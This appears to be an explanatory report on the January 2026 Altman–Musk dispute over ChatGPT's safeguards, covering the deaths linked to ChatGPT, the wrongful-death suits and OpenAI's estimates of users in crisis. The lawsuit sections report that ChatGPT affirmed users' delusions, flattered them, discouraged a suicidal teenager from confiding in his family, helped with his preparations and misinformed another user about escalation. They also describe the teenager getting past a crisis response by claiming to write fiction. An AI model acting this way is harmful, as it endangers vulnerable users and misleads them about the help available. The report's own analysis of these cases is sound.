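# Sam Altman's January 2026 defense of ChatGPT's safeguards for vulnerable users

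## What did Altman and Musk say in January 2026?

In January 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk argued on X, the social network Musk controls, about whether the chatbot ChatGPT is safe for people in poor mental health. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that released ChatGPT in 2022. He and Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, founded OpenAI with others in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Musk left its board in 2018 and in 2023 set up a rival company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

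By then Altman and Musk were already opponents in court. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) traced the rift to 2017, when Musk proposed taking full control of OpenAI. In his lawsuit, Musk accused the company's leaders of misleading him when they moved it towards making a profit. He had put in about $38 million, which he said was some 60 percent of the seed money. NDTV (2026) reported that he wanted up to $134 billion from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft. The week before the exchange, OpenAI had called the suit "part of a broader strategy of harassment" meant to help Musk's AI company. Jury selection was due in late April.

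In January 2026, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was still undecided, and each man stood to gain from damage to the other's reputation. That is a reason to check what they said, but not to assume that either was wrong. A jury in Oakland later found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that he said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality".

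A safeguard, which Altman calls a guardrail, is anything OpenAI builds into ChatGPT to prevent harmful answers or steer a user towards help, such as a refusal or a message with a crisis line's number. The default model is the language model (the system that writes the text) that answers unless the user picks another one. OpenAI replaces the default from time to time. GPT-4o was the default until August 2025, so a conversation from early 2025 is evidence about GPT-4o and only indirectly about the ChatGPT of January 2026. Weekly active users are the people who use ChatGPT at least once in a given week. OpenAI bases its percentages on that group, so it is the natural group to use when assessing Altman's remark about scale.

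### The posts of 19 and 20 January

In his first post, on Monday 19 January, Musk shared a report about a man who had killed his mother and himself after delusional conversations with ChatGPT. "This is diabolical," he wrote. "OpenAI's ChatGPT convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide!" He added that AI must "not pander to delusions". A lawsuit makes similar allegations about the case, which Musk stated as fact.

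On Tuesday 20 January, Musk reposted a claim from DogeDesigner, an influencer account that mostly covers cryptocurrency, that ChatGPT "has now been linked to 9 deaths". According to the post, people alleged that the chatbot's responses had led to suicide in five of those cases, among teenagers as well as adults. Musk added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

DogeDesigner gave no source for the nine deaths, and Forbes' *Musk And Altman Clash Over AI Safety* could not verify the number. But it was not outlandish, since Futurism's *Quadruple It* had earlier reached the same total by counting publicly reported deaths, and Business Insider's *The gloves are off* put the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI at eight or more. *Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT* (Rahul M, 2026) noted that OpenAI denied liability. The number came with no account of how strong the link was in each case. "Linked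 to" can cover both a death in which the chatbot encouraged someone and a death in which the person just used it a lot. Musk's advice dropped even the qualifier "linked to" and applied to everybody's loved ones, whether or not they were ill.

Accounts of the exchange differ slightly. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) said Musk shared a link to an article, while Forbes and several others said he reposted DogeDesigner, which matches the posts themselves. Business Insider placed Musk's warning "early on Tuesday morning" without naming a time zone. It probably meant American time, in which case it was also Tuesday in India, and Indian outlets gave the same date. Forbes and NDTV reported that Altman replied hours later, while Firstpost's *Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT* (2026) said he replied within minutes. Hours is more likely, since two outlets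 reported it and Forbes was writing that day, but either way the warning and the reply were both posted on 20 January.

Replying to Musk's post, Altman accused him of inconsistency for sometimes complaining about ChatGPT "being too restrictive" and now calling it "too relaxed". "Almost a billion people use it," Altman wrote, and some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He said OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility" and would keep doing its best, but that the deaths were "tragic and complicated situations" that deserved respect.

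Altman then made the main argument in his defense. He wrote that "it is genuinely hard" and that OpenAI has to "protect vulnerable users" while keeping its guardrails loose enough for everyone else to benefit from the product. The rest of the post was about Musk's companies.

Altman did not dispute the nine deaths or discuss any of them. Landymore found this evasive and, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, accused him of treating the deaths almost as "an inevitable consequence of the product's popularity". That is a little harsh, since Altman had just written about responsibility and tragedy, but it does expose the weakness in any appeal to the number of users. With enough users, some will die in any given week whatever the company does. The important number is how many of those deaths better safeguards would have prevented, and having many users does not make that number zero.

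### Autopilot and Grok

"Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," Altman continued. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay alert and remains in charge. Altman wrote that he had ridden in a car using it once and had thought it "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released".

Altman named no source for his figure of "more than 50" deaths. The closest match is Wikipedia's *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*, which as of October 2025 had 65 reported deaths, 54 of them verified by expert testimony or investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's own 2024 report had a lower total, 29 deaths in 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, according to flyingpenguin's *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths*, a blog post hostile to Tesla.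 Forbes gave matching round numbers. In some of those crashes, another vehicle had hit the Tesla.

Part of the gap comes from the dates, and part from what each compiler counts. *Tesla Deaths*, a public spreadsheet of fatal crashes involving the company's cars, has separate columns for deaths in which somebody claimed that Autopilot was on, deaths reported to NHTSA, and verified Autopilot deaths. Many of its rows have nothing to do with Autopilot, such as the one for a truck that hit a parked Tesla. Others list a death as verified based on a crash report to the regulator, with the circumstances marked as unclear. So Altman's figure is defensible, and his "apparently" and "related to" were sensible hedges. But like DogeDesigner's figure, it is a tally of deaths connected with a product, posted without a source.

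Neither tally can show which product is more dangerous. That requires a rate, meaning deaths divided by some measure of use, and a second rate to compare it with. After a driver died in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, Tesla announced that this was the first known death in more than 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on, compared with one death about every 94 million miles across all vehicles in the United States. Those numbers made Autopilot look safer than ordinary driving. But a driver in Handan, China, had died in a Tesla that January, and Chinese media later reported that Tesla had admitted Autopilot was engaged in that crash too. Counting both deaths, the rate becomes one per 65 million miles, which makes Autopilot look worse than ordinary driving. The roads also differed, since Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, while the national average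 covers every kind of road. Wikipedia's article cites an estimate that it would take billions of miles to settle the matter statistically.

For ChatGPT, it isn't clear what unit should replace the mile. Nine deaths among almost a billion users is roughly one per hundred million people, but that calculation counts someone who asked for a recipe the same as someone who talked to the chatbot every night for months. The nine are also only the deaths that became public, generally because a family sued or a reporter wrote about them. Dividing by hours of conversation would be better than dividing by users, but to estimate how many deaths the chatbot added, one would still need to know how many similar people would have died without it.

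A closer parallel between Autopilot and ChatGPT than the one Altman drew is the difficulty of assigning blame. In the Williston case, NHTSA's crash investigators held that the driver had failed to keep control of the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for so long. Over a different Florida crash, in 2019, a jury held Tesla 33 percent liable in a case with total damages of $329 million, Business Insider reported. Calling a crash "related to Autopilot" therefore did not mean that Tesla was wholly at fault or free of blame. Blame is harder to assign in lawsuits over ChatGPT, because the link between the product and a death runs through a person's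 state of mind, and there is no equivalent of a vehicle log to record it.

About xAI, Altman wrote only that he would not "even start on some of the Grok decisions", without saying which ones. Readers that week would have thought of the sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, that users had been getting Grok to generate. AP News (2026) had reported on 9 January that Grok was restricting image generation after a global backlash. Two days after Altman's post, The New York Times (2026) reported new estimates that the chatbot had flooded X with millions of such images within days. Older controversies included a spree of posts in which Grok praised Nazis and called itself "MechaHitler".

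All this makes Musk a less credible critic of ChatGPT. Altman told him, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far," and he had a point about Grok. OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says that Musk again tied ChatGPT to suicides and claimed a safer record for Grok in a deposition reported in February. But even if Autopilot and Grok were as bad as Altman implied, that would not make ChatGPT any safer.

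### Four claims that can be checked

Without the counter-attack, Altman's defense comes down to four claims.

1. ChatGPT has almost a billion users. Altman did not say whether he meant per week, per month or ever, though weekly active users is the usual measure. The claim matters because of what it does to small percentages. If one user in a thousand is in serious trouble, that is about a million people.

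2. Some of those users are in a fragile mental state. Altman wrote "may be", but with an audience that size it is close to certain. The harder matter is how many there are, and whether OpenAI can tell which ones they are while they are typing.

3. Critics attack OpenAI from both sides, for restricting too much and for restricting too little. Strictly, Altman said this only of Musk, and gave no example. The broader version is the more interesting one, and there is some support for it: Landymore recalled that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users complained that its successor was too cold. Even so, complaints from two directions do not show that a company has found the right place to stand. Both sets of critics can be right, about different conversations.

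4. Protecting vulnerable users while keeping ChatGPT useful to the rest is genuinely hard. This assumes a trade-off, in which a safeguard that helps one person gets in another's way. Some safeguards surely work like that. Others may cost ordinary users next to nothing, and where that is so, difficulty is a much weaker excuse for not having them.

All four claims could be true whether a company's safeguards were excellent or almost nonexistent. Altman mentioned "our guardrails" but didn't name any. He gave no test results or dates for improvements, and he didn't mention age prediction, a system for spotting users under 18 that OpenAI launched the same day. TechRadar added the missing details in its own coverage, writing that ChatGPT looks for signs of distress, halts some interactions and directs people to mental health resources.

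## Which deaths had been linked to ChatGPT, and on what evidence?

By 20 January 2026, families, lawyers and reporters had linked at least ten deaths to ChatGPT. Most of their evidence was chat logs, the saved transcripts of users' conversations with the chatbot. The logs are good evidence of how ChatGPT responded, but much weaker evidence that a particular person would have lived if it had responded better.

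### Where the number nine came from

DogeDesigner's figures most likely came from the Futurism count, which Dupré published in *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade* about a week after a batch of lawsuits was filed on 6 November 2025. She also wrote that lawsuits attributed five suicides to the chatbot, two of them by teenagers. The only evidence for the connection is that DogeDesigner's post had the same two numbers and the same mix of teens and adults. The post opened with "BREAKING", according to the full text in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths*, but if the figures did come from Futurism, they were about two months old when Musk reposted them.

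Dupré lists only eight of the nine deaths: the five suicides in lawsuits and the deaths of Alex Taylor, Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg. The caption under her article's photograph also gives the total as "at least eight". The ninth may be Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother had written about her in The New York Times that August, but Dupré did not name her.

The figure of five includes only suicides that had led to lawsuits by then. There were other suicides among the nine deaths, including Soelberg's. Adams is on the list because of her son's use of ChatGPT, not her own.

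A looser definition of a death linked to ChatGPT would have given a total above nine. On 1 January 2025, a soldier died in Las Vegas, where he had set up a bomb outside a hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up explosives, but the count of nine doesn't seem to include his death.

### The cases public by 20 January 2026

| Who died, and age | Date of death | How the case became public | What the family, estate or press reports allege |
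|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | February 2025 | Mother's essay, August 2025 | She confided in a ChatGPT "therapist", which could not alert anyone |
| Adam Raine, 16 | 11 April 2025 | Parents' suit, 26 August 2025 | ChatGPT gave him information on methods and discouraged him from telling his family |
| Alex Taylor, 35 | 25 April 2025 | Press reports | A breakdown centered on ChatGPT ended in a fatal confrontation with police |
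| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | June 2025 | Father's suit, 6 November 2025 | ChatGPT answered questions that helped him prepare |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | July 2025 | Parents' suit, 6 November 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and then encouraged his suicide |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | August 2025 | Mother's suit, 6 November 2025 | He disclosed his plans and nobody intervened |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | August 2025 | Wife's suit, 6 November 2025 | ChatGPT fed delusions that had already put him in hospital |
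| Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | 5 August 2025 | Suit by Adams's estate, December 2025 | ChatGPT affirmed his belief that she was plotting against him, and he killed her and himself |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | By 2 November 2025 | Mother's suit, January 2026 | ChatGPT is "inherently dangerous", and he died after long, emotional chats with it |

The cases are mainly evidence about GPT-4o. All the suits concern that model. Rottenberg and Taylor also died while it was the default, though users could pick another. Gordon died after OpenAI had replaced it as the default, but by then OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

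On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had already sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, filed seven lawsuits over ChatGPT in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four of the suits concerned deaths. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are alive and allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, had used it as a "resource tool" for more than two years before, in his account, it changed without warning.

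The fullest list of the early suits is in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order with the plaintiffs' petition attached. The petition is reliable enough on who sued and when, but less reliable on what happened to each person. The lawyers used identical wording to attribute all five deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", even though the Raines' own complaint describes a boy with anxiety and suicidal thoughts, not delusions. They also gave Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

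The individual complaints are more specific. Shamblin was a successful student from a loving family who first used ChatGPT for homework, according to a summary of his parents' complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). His parents blame the move to GPT-4o for his isolation and mental illness, and they quote months of his conversations, including approving messages ChatGPT sent in the last hours of his life. Lacey's father called his son's death the foreseeable result of a decision to cut short safety testing. Ceccanti went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy after being hospitalized with a psychotic episode.

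Enneking's family alleges that ChatGPT told him OpenAI would escalate only "imminent plans with specifics" to the authorities, and that he then supplied specifics and nobody came. The chat log would make this unusually easy to check. But Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) had reported in August that OpenAI was not referring any self-harm conversations to law enforcement. If the log matches the family's account, ChatGPT misinformed a suicidal man about OpenAI's procedures.

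All these suits treat ChatGPT as a defective product. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed it badly, tested it too little and failed to warn people. They object particularly to its memory for intimate details and to its sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The four families who sued in November over deaths also invoke a California law against deliberately encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins allege manslaughter as well. These are civil suits, but evidence that a defendant broke a criminal law can help to prove negligence. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

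First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in December over the killing that Musk called "diabolical". Fortune (2025) described the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, and the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft. The estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" to release GPT-4o, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had shortened the testing. Soelberg believed that Adams, his mother, was trying to poison him through his car's vents, and ChatGPT reportedly agreed that his fears were justified. That is serious, but it falls short of Musk's claim that ChatGPT persuaded him to kill her.

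Rottenberg's case is the least like the others. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in her essay that Rottenberg had confided for months in "Harry", a therapist persona she had set up with a ChatGPT prompt. Her parents found the conversations five months after she died. Harry had advised her to seek more help, but Reiley complained that a human therapist who heard the same things might have had to act on them. She asked whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm.

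### Adam Raine

The Raine case has the most detailed public record. Adam Raine was a high school student in California. The *First Amended Complaint* in his parents' suit, prepared by their law firm, Edelson PC, in October 2025, covers seven months of his conversations with GPT-4o. The conversations began in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry, university admissions and the rules for young drivers.

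Later that autumn he began writing about loneliness and feeling nothing. In December he told ChatGPT that it was calming to know he could commit suicide, and it replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents allege that from January it gave him information about suicide methods. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts.

His parents emphasized how ChatGPT responded when he thought of telling someone. After one attempt, he tried to get his mother to notice an injury. When she did not, ChatGPT wrote, "You're not invisible to me." A few days later, it called not opening up to her for now "honestly wise." When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. In his last days, it offered to help with a suicide note and answered practical questions about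 his preparations.

The complaint gives two dates for the exchange about the note, five days before his death in one passage and the day before his death in another.

The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate program that labels messages and images for risks such as self-harm. The classifier gave 181 of those messages a probability above 50 percent and 23 a probability above 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded that he was 16. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes another figure from the original complaint, a self-harm risk score of 0 percent for the last photograph Adam sent, which showed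 his preparations.

The number of flags is the most damaging of these figures. Hundreds of flagged messages on one teenager's account, arriving faster every month, are hard to dismiss as false positives. If the figures are right, OpenAI's software had detected the crisis. The family alleges that it neither ended a conversation nor started any emergency procedure.

The sixfold ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because ChatGPT writes long replies. When Adam told it in about 30 words that it was his only friend, it replied with 384 words, according to PolitiFact. The word "suicide" also appears in referrals to crisis lines, so a chatbot that made more referrals would have a higher ratio.

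*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers, also gives monthly figures. Self-harm language appeared in 1.6 percent of Adam's chats in January, when he had a few dozen a day, and in 17 percent in April, when he had about 300 a day. That is about 50 a day in April, or more than 500 before he died, which is more than the classifier flagged in all seven months. The lawyers must have used a broader test than OpenAI's software did, or counted ChatGPT's messages along with Adam's, so the two sets of numbers measure different things.

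The lawyers connect the rise to changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Before May 2024, they write, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. That month OpenAI told it to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. Then, on 12 February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" category and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose steeply over the next two months. But one boy's usage isn't enough to tell whether it rose because of the new rule or because he was getting worse. It also isn't obvious that a flat refusal to talk about self-harm would have been good for him, though a refusal to discuss methods surely would have been.

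OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chats showed that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had reached out to people who, he said, ignored him.

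OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the original complaint had used "selective portions of his chats". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the missing context may yet become public.

The family's own complaint supports parts of this defense. Adam wrote that he had been suicidal "since I was like 11", and ChatGPT did sometimes offer crisis resources. He got past one such response by saying he was building a character. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT had already suggested he might be asking for a piece of writing, and offered to help if so. A hundred referrals is also less impressive given that 377 messages were flagged. Even if every referral had followed a flagged message, most flagged messages could have gone without one.

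OpenAI's weakest argument is that Adam misused the product. In its filing, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Whether or not that argument succeeds in court, OpenAI could have foreseen that a suicidal teenager would ask a chatbot about suicide, and eight weeks later Altman said the company had to protect users like him.

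### What "linked" can mean

In its weakest sense, "linked" means only that someone used ChatGPT and later died. In an interview after the Raines sued, Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then kill themselves. Without a count of such deaths, he took roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that about a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, as about a tenth of the world did. The family's lawyers presented the estimate as an admission, but it assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

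A stronger meaning of "linked" is that ChatGPT failed to help when it had a chance to. The public evidence supports at most this claim in Rottenberg's case. The charge is serious only if the chatbot could have done something better, such as alerting a person, and if doing so would probably have worked.

ChatGPT can also reinforce a belief that makes someone dangerous to themselves or others, as the Adams and Ceccanti families allege. Chat logs can be fairly direct evidence of this, because they record both the delusion and ChatGPT's agreement with it. It is harder to tell how much the agreement strengthened the delusion, since people often hold on to persecutory delusions without encouragement.

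In its strongest sense, "linked" means that ChatGPT caused the death and that the person would otherwise have lived. Adam Raine's parents and the families who sued in November make that claim. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a jury could accept that Raine had been suicidal since childhood and still hold OpenAI liable.

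A complete chat log shows what ChatGPT wrote, what it was replying to, whether it offered a crisis line, and whether the user had told it their age. That is enough to decide whether a safeguard failed. If a 16-year-old had described several suicide attempts and ChatGPT gave him practical help with another, the safeguard failed, regardless of what he would have done without the help.

The log cannot show what the user was thinking, what he read elsewhere, or what his family and friends were saying to him that week. It can also mislead readers about his intentions, since people lie to chatbots, as Raine did when he said he was asking about a fictional character. Most readers have seen only the passages that one side's lawyers chose. OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation is fair, but some of those passages would be hard to see as harmless even in context.

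Above all, logs from people who died cannot show how often ChatGPT changes whether someone dies, no matter how many logs there are. That would require a comparison with people who had similar histories but did not use ChatGPT, or used a safer version of it. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would not be enough, because lonely and distressed people may be more likely to become heavy users. Publicity also skews the known cases toward harm, because nobody sues over a conversation that prevented a suicide, and few people would hear of it.

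Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether self-harm among users changed around August 2025, when OpenAI changed the default model for everyone. They would need both OpenAI's usage data and health records, and joining the two would raise obvious privacy problems. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude from the logs that ChatGPT contributed to some of these deaths, at least in the Raine case, but any figure for how many deaths it caused is a guess.

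### The lawsuits after January 2026

On 3 February 2026, two weeks after Altman's post, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California agreed to bring twelve of the suits, including the Raine, Adams and Gordon cases, before a single judge. He recommended San Francisco as the venue. His order put the cases on hold until the new judge was in place and did not decide who was to blame. OpenAI supported the arrangement, while the Raines and First County Bank, both represented by Jay Edelson, opposed it.

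OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) that it expected more filings, and it asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is reasonable advice about any lawsuit, and it applies equally to OpenAI's own summary of Adam Raine's history.

The new cases soon extended beyond suicide. In May, the OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, noted legal action after a California student who had been asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs died of an overdose. He died in May 2025, which adds an eleventh death to those from before the exchange between Musk and Altman. The same entry covers a student in Florida who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a shooting. The Florida Attorney General has since sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection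 law. In June, a mother sued over the death of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026).

By 4 September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits alleging psychological harm, injury or death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty-seven of them concern one event, the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Months earlier, OpenAI had considered warning the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. It deactivated the account instead, and the shooter opened another. Those suits dispute what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and the plaintiffs do not have to rely only on what the chatbot wrote.

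In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib that April. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 also sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT provided a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. Both deaths occurred after Altman's January defense, so they can't count against it. They also occurred after GPT-4o had stopped being the default model, so GPT-4o may not be to blame for every death linked to ChatGPT.

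## How many ChatGPT users were in a fragile state, and can they be found?

Three months before Altman's post, OpenAI's estimates implied that more than a million people a week were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT, so Altman understated the problem when he said that some users "may be" in a fragile state. Software can find many of these people, but they are such a small share of all users that even a good detector may flag more people who are safe than people who are in danger.

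### Was it almost a billion?

Altman's "almost a billion" was a generous rounding. In autumn 2025 he had put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million weekly users, as the internet ethicist Irina Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI was still using that number in January 2026. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) refers to "more than 800 million regular users", and a speaker at an OpenAI event on 15 January, five days before Altman's reply to Musk, also gave 800 million a week. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) raised the figure to "more than 900M" on 27 February.

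ChatGPT probably had between 800 and 900 million users on 20 January. In early February, Altman told staff that it was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026). If it grew at a steady 10 percent and had 900 million users in late February, it would have had about 800 million on 20 January. If growth was slower in January, the number would have been somewhat higher.

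OpenAI missed its goal of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT neared that number only in mid-2026, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). If Altman meant monthly users, the count would have been higher.

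The rounding hardly affects Altman's argument. If 0.15 percent of users are in trouble, that is 1.2 million people out of 800 million, or 1.5 million out of a billion.

### OpenAI's estimates

Altman had used similar language in 2025, when he wrote on X that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) quoted the remark in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published figures for that percentage in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

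| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. Journalists converted them into numbers of people, for example in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, for instance by holding delusions. Mania involves grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep, according to a definition quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The third row covers what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense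 of relationships, well-being or duties.

Adding up the rows gives 2.96 million people, but this counts some users more than once because they show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI noted the overlap without measuring it, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, with complete overlap, to the full 2.96 million, with none.

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The user percentage counts only people whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The message percentage also counts implicit indicators and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan). So the 1.2 million figure leaves out people who only hinted at suicide or who wrote about wanting to die without mentioning a plan or intention.

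The German news report *ChatGPT*, from heise online, misreported the 0.15 percent of users as 0.15 percent of conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. One person can have many conversations in a week, so a share of users can't be treated as a share of conversations.

The share of messages that show signs of crisis is small partly because people in crisis also ask ChatGPT about ordinary things. In its January healthcare report, OpenAI wrote that more than 5 percent of all messages concerned healthcare, and that these averaged "billions of messages each week". Even one billion would imply a weekly total of roughly 20 billion messages, or about 25 per user. On that rough total, 0.05 percent is 10 million messages a week with some indication of suicidal thoughts or intent. For psychosis and mania, the total implies only about four messages with such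 signs per affected user each week, which gives a detector little evidence.

### What OpenAI was counting

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team based the estimates on a statistical sample of conversations it analyzed after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The team looked for signs in the text and did not examine the users. A novelist drafting a suicidal character's diary could look like a person at risk. This method could also miss someone in danger who claims to be writing fiction, as Adam Raine did when he told ChatGPT he was building a character. Someone who is suicidal but only asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet doesn't appear in the figures.

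The numbers also depend on how OpenAI defines each problem. The company wrote its own detailed guides to the signs of each one, and clinicians it consulted endorsed the areas it had chosen. This is a sensible start, but no guide can settle exactly when fondness for a chatbot becomes unhealthy. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect because the problems are so rare.

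False positives could account for much of the published suicide figure. If the method wrongly counted just one in a thousand people who had shown no suicidal intent, it would report a rate of 0.1 percent even if nobody on ChatGPT was suicidal. That is two thirds of the published rate. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it did not give an error rate with the estimates, so "around a million" is about as precise as the suicide figure can be.

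These estimates describe ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, but most of the deaths described above involved GPT-4o. There is no matching figure from the spring of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Raines' complaint describes moderation software that was already scoring messages for self-harm, though this does not mean that anyone was studying the scores.

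The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, since users may have been distressed before they started using it. Platformer said it was an open question how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions. It hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within a year to show whether the company's changes had made the problems less common. A fall would be encouraging, though it could also mean that distressed users had moved to another chatbot.

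OpenAI had some evidence on who fared worst. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Heavy use may therefore be a warning sign, but this finding doesn't show whether it caused the worse outcomes.

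### Comparison with the general population

In the United States, 5.3 percent of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 1.8 percent made a plan and 0.9 percent attempted suicide. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, the rates were 10.3, 5.1 and 2.9 percent. These figures come from the government's annual survey of more than 60,000 people, published by SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use.

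Rates of suicidal thinking vary between countries and surveys. *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany* (Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.0 percent of adults in Germany had seriously thought about suicide in the previous year, based on a 2024 survey of 27,102 people. International surveys from 2001 to 2007 found much lower averages, about 2 percent in both rich and poorer countries, according to *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*.

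Comparing these rates with OpenAI's far lower 0.15 percent is misleading because the surveys cover a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week. The surveys also ask people directly, while ChatGPT users have to bring up the subject themselves.

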